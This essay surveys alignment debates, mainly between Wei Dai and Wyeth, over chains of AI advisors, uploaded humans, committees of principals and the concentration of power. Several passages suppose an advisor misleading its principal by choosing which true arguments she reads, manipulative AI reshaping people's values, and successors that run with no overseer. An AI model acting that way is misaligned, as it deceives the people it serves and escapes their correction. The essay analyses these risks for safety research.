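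One safety researcher replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react, so they should often notice when their reactions no longer fit. Explicit reasoning has also worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that this protects people from one another much of the time. But he pointed out that both can fail in the same direction, and that cults succeed even though their persuaders are only human.

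Another critic argued that people who can recognise the situations in which their values fail are already protected, and that if people never can, nobody could solve the problem, because solving it would mean recognising those situations. But people recognise some mistakes too late. Someone who joins a cult may not see it clearly until ten years after leaving, and a principal who took that long to see her mistake might have acted on it long before.

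A more basic objection is that a person's values cannot be wrong, because they are the standard. Faced with something completely alien, she might just be indifferent. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought some values are plainly more arbitrary than others. If a cosmic ray struck someone's brain and gave her a new desire, most people would not regard it as hers in the way that a value from her childhood is. He thought that whatever a person's mind happens to produce in an alien situation is closer to the desire caused by the cosmic ray.

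### Whether careful people would end up agreeing

If good people came to agree after enough thought, it would hardly matter which of them the developers chose. Dai is pessimistic about such agreement. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks the vast majority lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to improve their values by reflecting on them. He also regards morality as largely a contest for status, which people rarely discuss because admitting to it lowers their own status.

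Arguments also multiply faster than anyone can read them. If one argument drew three replies and every reply drew three more, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049 replies. Dai notes that philosophers who have read the same part of such a tree of arguments often reach different conclusions, and that deciding which part to explore next takes judgement. An advisor could therefore mislead the principal without lying. It could lead her to either side of many questions by choosing which true and relevant arguments she reads.

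Dai expects AI to make this worse by default. Training works best where there is plenty of data or quick feedback, and philosophy has little of either. AI systems may therefore become better at convincing people of bad ideas than at finding good ones. An episode of the podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, since they would have to judge work beyond their level.

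A principal's mistake about values could also become permanent. Christiano expected corrigible agents to help their overseer correct such mistakes, but in ARAD the successor becomes the next principal and has no overseer. So the chain lacks this protection unless slightly wrong values tend to correct themselves.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai asks whether values close to human ones tend to correct themselves. Participants in a discussion of this question suggested that the range of values that do might be very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. A principal who was wrong about how to treat animals might recover by reading and thinking, but one who had stopped caring whether she was wrong would not.

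Caution can also lock in mistakes. The same Forethought episode suggests that if people rejected moral conclusions that seemed weird to them, they could get stuck with something mediocre. A panel of educated Europeans who screened for weirdness in 1700 would probably have rejected votes for women. Developers who check a successor's moral judgement against their own would be screening in the same way, but if they accepted every strange conclusion, they couldn't tell moral progress from a breakdown in the successor's judgement.

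*Wei Dai's Shortform* concludes that people should for now build up and preserve "normative option value", the ability to do the best thing later, with as many resources as possible. Someone discussing Dai's worries suggested appointing twenty groups of philosophers, picking one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after thirty years. No group would gain much from arguing for its own interests, since it would probably never have any influence. The delay would also give everyone time to find mistakes, but a chain of advisors that had to keep up with competitors could not wait that long.

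### Dai's exchange with Wyeth

Wyeth, by contrast, writes in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that he does not believe "human values" exist apart from particular people. He advocates only "single-to-single alignment", in which one AI serves one person.

In the discussion that followed, Dai suspected that this depended on a disputed position in ethics. People's wishes are often vague and inconsistent. If there are facts about how to correctly turn them into definite preferences, a machine might discover those facts without copying anyone. A copied person might never discover them, or might not care to. If there are no such facts, running the person's own mind may be the only way to find out what she wants.

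Wyeth agreed that he held roughly the second position. He added that a person's values may be about as complex as her mind, so evaluating them exactly would mean running her mind. But he was also unsure whether a single person's values always settle on one result, and guessed that it depends on her surroundings. This weakens the contrast he draws between one person and humanity. If the harbour master would want different things after ten years at sea than after ten years in a monastery, even an AI that served only her would depend on which ten years somebody chose for her.

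Dai asked whether it was acceptable to base a plan on an ethical assumption that philosophers are unlikely to settle in time. Wyeth answered that his plan did not need the assumption. He argued that as long as some copies could work out what they ought to want, those copies could prosper. He added that developers could choose the first few batches for philosophical ability to keep early misconceptions from becoming permanent.

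Dai saw two problems with choosing people this way. He said philosophical ability correlates with atheism, so many people would object that the first batch did not represent them. The members of that batch might also not copy anyone else once they had power. Wyeth could not promise that they would, and said only that if he were among the first, he would probably bring in many people from the rationalist community around LessWrong next, and would not try to take control alone.

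Dai also feared what cruel people might do with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Wyeth shared this fear but thought good government of the copies could deal with it. He admitted the human record is mixed, since countries with laws against cruelty to animals also have factory farms. He was less concerned about losing 10% or 20% of what the future could hold, because his first aim was to stop AI from killing everyone.

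Much of their disagreement is about how long people have. Dai would pause AI development until someone has clearly solved metaphilosophy, and would consider copying people only after several decades and some enhancement of human intelligence. Wyeth said a long pause sounded great but did not expect one, because a pause gets harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. Dai's standard is better if people have fifty years to prepare, but if they have only five, insisting on it might leave the outcome to developers who have never thought about the question.

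### One person, a committee or a hierarchy

The theory is simplest with a single principal, because there is only one set of values by which to judge harm and one person for the successor to imitate. But she may be a terrible person. One critic of ARAD mentioned Stalin, Pol Pot and Idi Amin, and added that even ordinary people put themselves, their relatives and their allies first, which an aligned AI should not do.

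Another commenter argued for a large committee. He wrote that no one person can represent the whole range of human values, and that a group is harder to fool. He also thought a group could safely consult a smarter advisor than any of its members could alone, and proposed a fixed ratio of perhaps ten members to each advisor. An advisor at the third level would then ultimately depend on a thousand people, so he suggested capping the size of the human committee and keeping the ratio only between AI systems. Researchers could set the ratio by measuring how much better several language models do on a test together than the best of them does alone.

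Whether a committee is harder to fool than one person depends on how it votes and how hard the trap is to spot. If eleven members judge advice independently and each would spot a trap 70% of the time, a majority spots it 92% of the time. But if the advisor is smart enough that each member spots the trap only 40% of the time, a majority spots it just 25% of the time, which is worse than one member alone. A committee that rejected advice whenever any member was suspicious would catch more than 99% of these harder traps. But if each member also wrongly suspected one good suggestion in ten, that committee would accept only 31% of good suggestions.

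A committee's majority preferences can also be circular, and adding members does not rule this out. Suppose three members must decide whether a valley should become a farm, a nature reserve or a town. From best to worst, the first member ranks the options farm, reserve, town; the second ranks them reserve, town, farm; and the third ranks them town, farm, reserve. Two of the three then prefer the farm to the reserve, two prefer the reserve to the town, and two prefer the town to the farm. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. An advisor might be able to influence that order just by providing some proofs sooner than others. ARAD's guarantee also becomes hard to state, because a group with circular preferences has no consistent values by which to judge harm.

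Wyeth made a similar point when a reader suggested a single network that imitated all of humanity. He replied that such a network would not have values until somebody chose a way to extract a consensus, such as a vote, and that the result would depend on arbitrary choices. Leong raises a related concern about blending the principles of wise people. Warren Buffett may give good advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual life, but a mixture might be foolish by both men's standards.

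The critic who mentioned Stalin preferred a hierarchy in which society as a whole could overrule the current user on anything sufficiently important. In practice he expected more levels, perhaps humanity first, then a country, the company that owns the system, and the user. AI companies already train their models to refuse criminal requests, and he expected governments to write such limits into law. Wyeth replied that ARAD could handle this fairly easily by building the restrictions into the protocol.

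This is plausible in the early stages, when people outside the chain can inspect the software and punish a principal who changes it. But the protocol is there to protect the principal from her advisor. Protecting society from her is a different task, because she helps to design each new version and is the person best placed to find a way around it. A rule that she must obey the law would also do little to restrain a president who controls the legislature. Under a hierarchy, the outcome depends on whether the people at the top are good, rather than on whether the user is.

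### Ten principals in parallel

Wyeth prefers many separate principals. He thinks having many makes it less necessary for each one to be good, and he does not want to concentrate power in a *singleton*, a single agent with control over everything. When the critic objected that people are not aligned with one another, Wyeth replied that humans have "gotten along okay so far". In the later discussion he suggested copying more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be evil, the others would have to band together and enforce norms.

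As an illustration, take ten principals, each with a 25% chance of going wrong, the figure Wyeth gave for his whole scheme. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten turn out well is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%,

but the chance that at least six do is 92%. With a single principal, the chance of a good outcome is 75%. Ten principals are therefore much safer than one if six good ones can restrain four bad ones. If a single bad one can destroy everybody, they are much more dangerous, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is 94%.

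Failures are unlikely to be independent. If all ten chains use the same protocol, a mistake in its central theorem affects all of them, and if they use the same training method, all ten may lose the same rare refusals. The last column of the table assumes a 20% chance of a shared fault that ruins every principal. Without that fault, each principal has a separate 6.25% chance of going wrong, so the total risk for each is still 25%.

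| Outcome | Independent failures | Some shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 turn out well | 6% | 42% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 53% | 78% |
| At least 6 of 10 | 92% | 80% |
| At least 60 of 100 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

If principals fail independently, adding more of them makes it almost certain that most will turn out well, but if they share a fault, the chance can't rise above 80% however many there are. However, shared failures make it more likely that all ten turn out well. Developers who believe that one bad principal could ruin everything should therefore worry less about variety and more about the quality of their common method.

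Developers who trust a majority to keep order should make the chains as different as possible, using different companies, base models, protocols and kinds of people. But each protocol needs its own proof, and a team that splits its effort across five protocols will probably make more mistakes in each than if it had worked on one.

Who owns the computers also matters. Ten principals running on one company's computers are not independent powers, because the company could alter or switch off any of them.

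### When one of them becomes too powerful

The critic disputed that humans have got along well enough. He argued that people cooperate when they have roughly equal power, but that their record is dreadful when a few have far more than the rest, and that very few dictatorships turn out well for anyone outside the dictator's circle. If superintelligent AI serves only its users, access to it can give them every other kind of power, and people with power tend to find ways to monopolise it. Wyeth answered that preventing this was his reason for augmenting many people.

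Similar worries influence how companies design AI. According to a participant in a 2026 discussion, the constitution that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave is meant to balance obedience against independent ethical judgement, because each is dangerous alone. He wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees misuse and the consolidation of power as the dangers of pure obedience. A chain of advisors has the same dangers because it is intended to keep serving the first principal's values, whatever they are.

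A reader of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* feared that people would run private servers full of copied humans and do whatever they liked to them without anyone noticing. He argued that democratic governments are stable partly because their citizens could overthrow them. He did not expect any government to keep defending the rights of copies on a private server, because they could not revolt. He thought copying people would allow larger differences in power than have ever existed. Wyeth replied that nobody could predict such a society in detail, and that a great deal of planning would go into it once the technology looked practical. But as the technology gets closer to that point, the companies closest to building it will also have more influence over the plans.

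Even good principals may have reason to gather power. A principal who followed Dai's advice to preserve her options would want as many resources as possible until she knew what was right. The others could not easily tell her from someone who wanted the resources for herself, so they might start competing for resources too.

Bad principals could also try to change the good ones' values. Dai argues that manipulating people is easier than protecting them, because a manipulative AI can measure its success by whether people have adopted the new values. A protective AI has to separate manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People with simple, fixed values can have their AI block any message that might change their minds, but people who think they may be wrong and want to learn have to stay open to such messages.

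The alignment tax creates a further danger because a competitor may choose to avoid it. Another reader of the uploading post asked which company would win if one used only faithful copies of humans and a rival built minds from scratch. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, but the rival's minds might hold a million, divide into several thinkers and merge again.

Wyeth thought there were many ways for the first company to win. Governments might ban reckless modifications, or copies might learn to improve themselves using almost no extra resources. Early copies might take some decisive action to stop the rival. If most companies adopted reasonable standards from the start, those companies might also keep control of most resources over time. He thought the copies could figure this out.

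Holding most of the resources would not protect the restricted principals for long if the restrictions kept slowing their growth. Suppose ten principals start with one unit of resources each. Nine keep to their protocols and double their resources every year, while the tenth drops the protocol and doubles its resources every six months. After three years, the nine together hold 72 units and the tenth holds 64, but after four, they hold 144 and it holds 256. Even if the restricted principals had started with 99% of the resources, the unrestricted one would overtake them in less than seven years. They would have to stop it before then, or find a way to grow as fast without giving up the rules that keep them safe.
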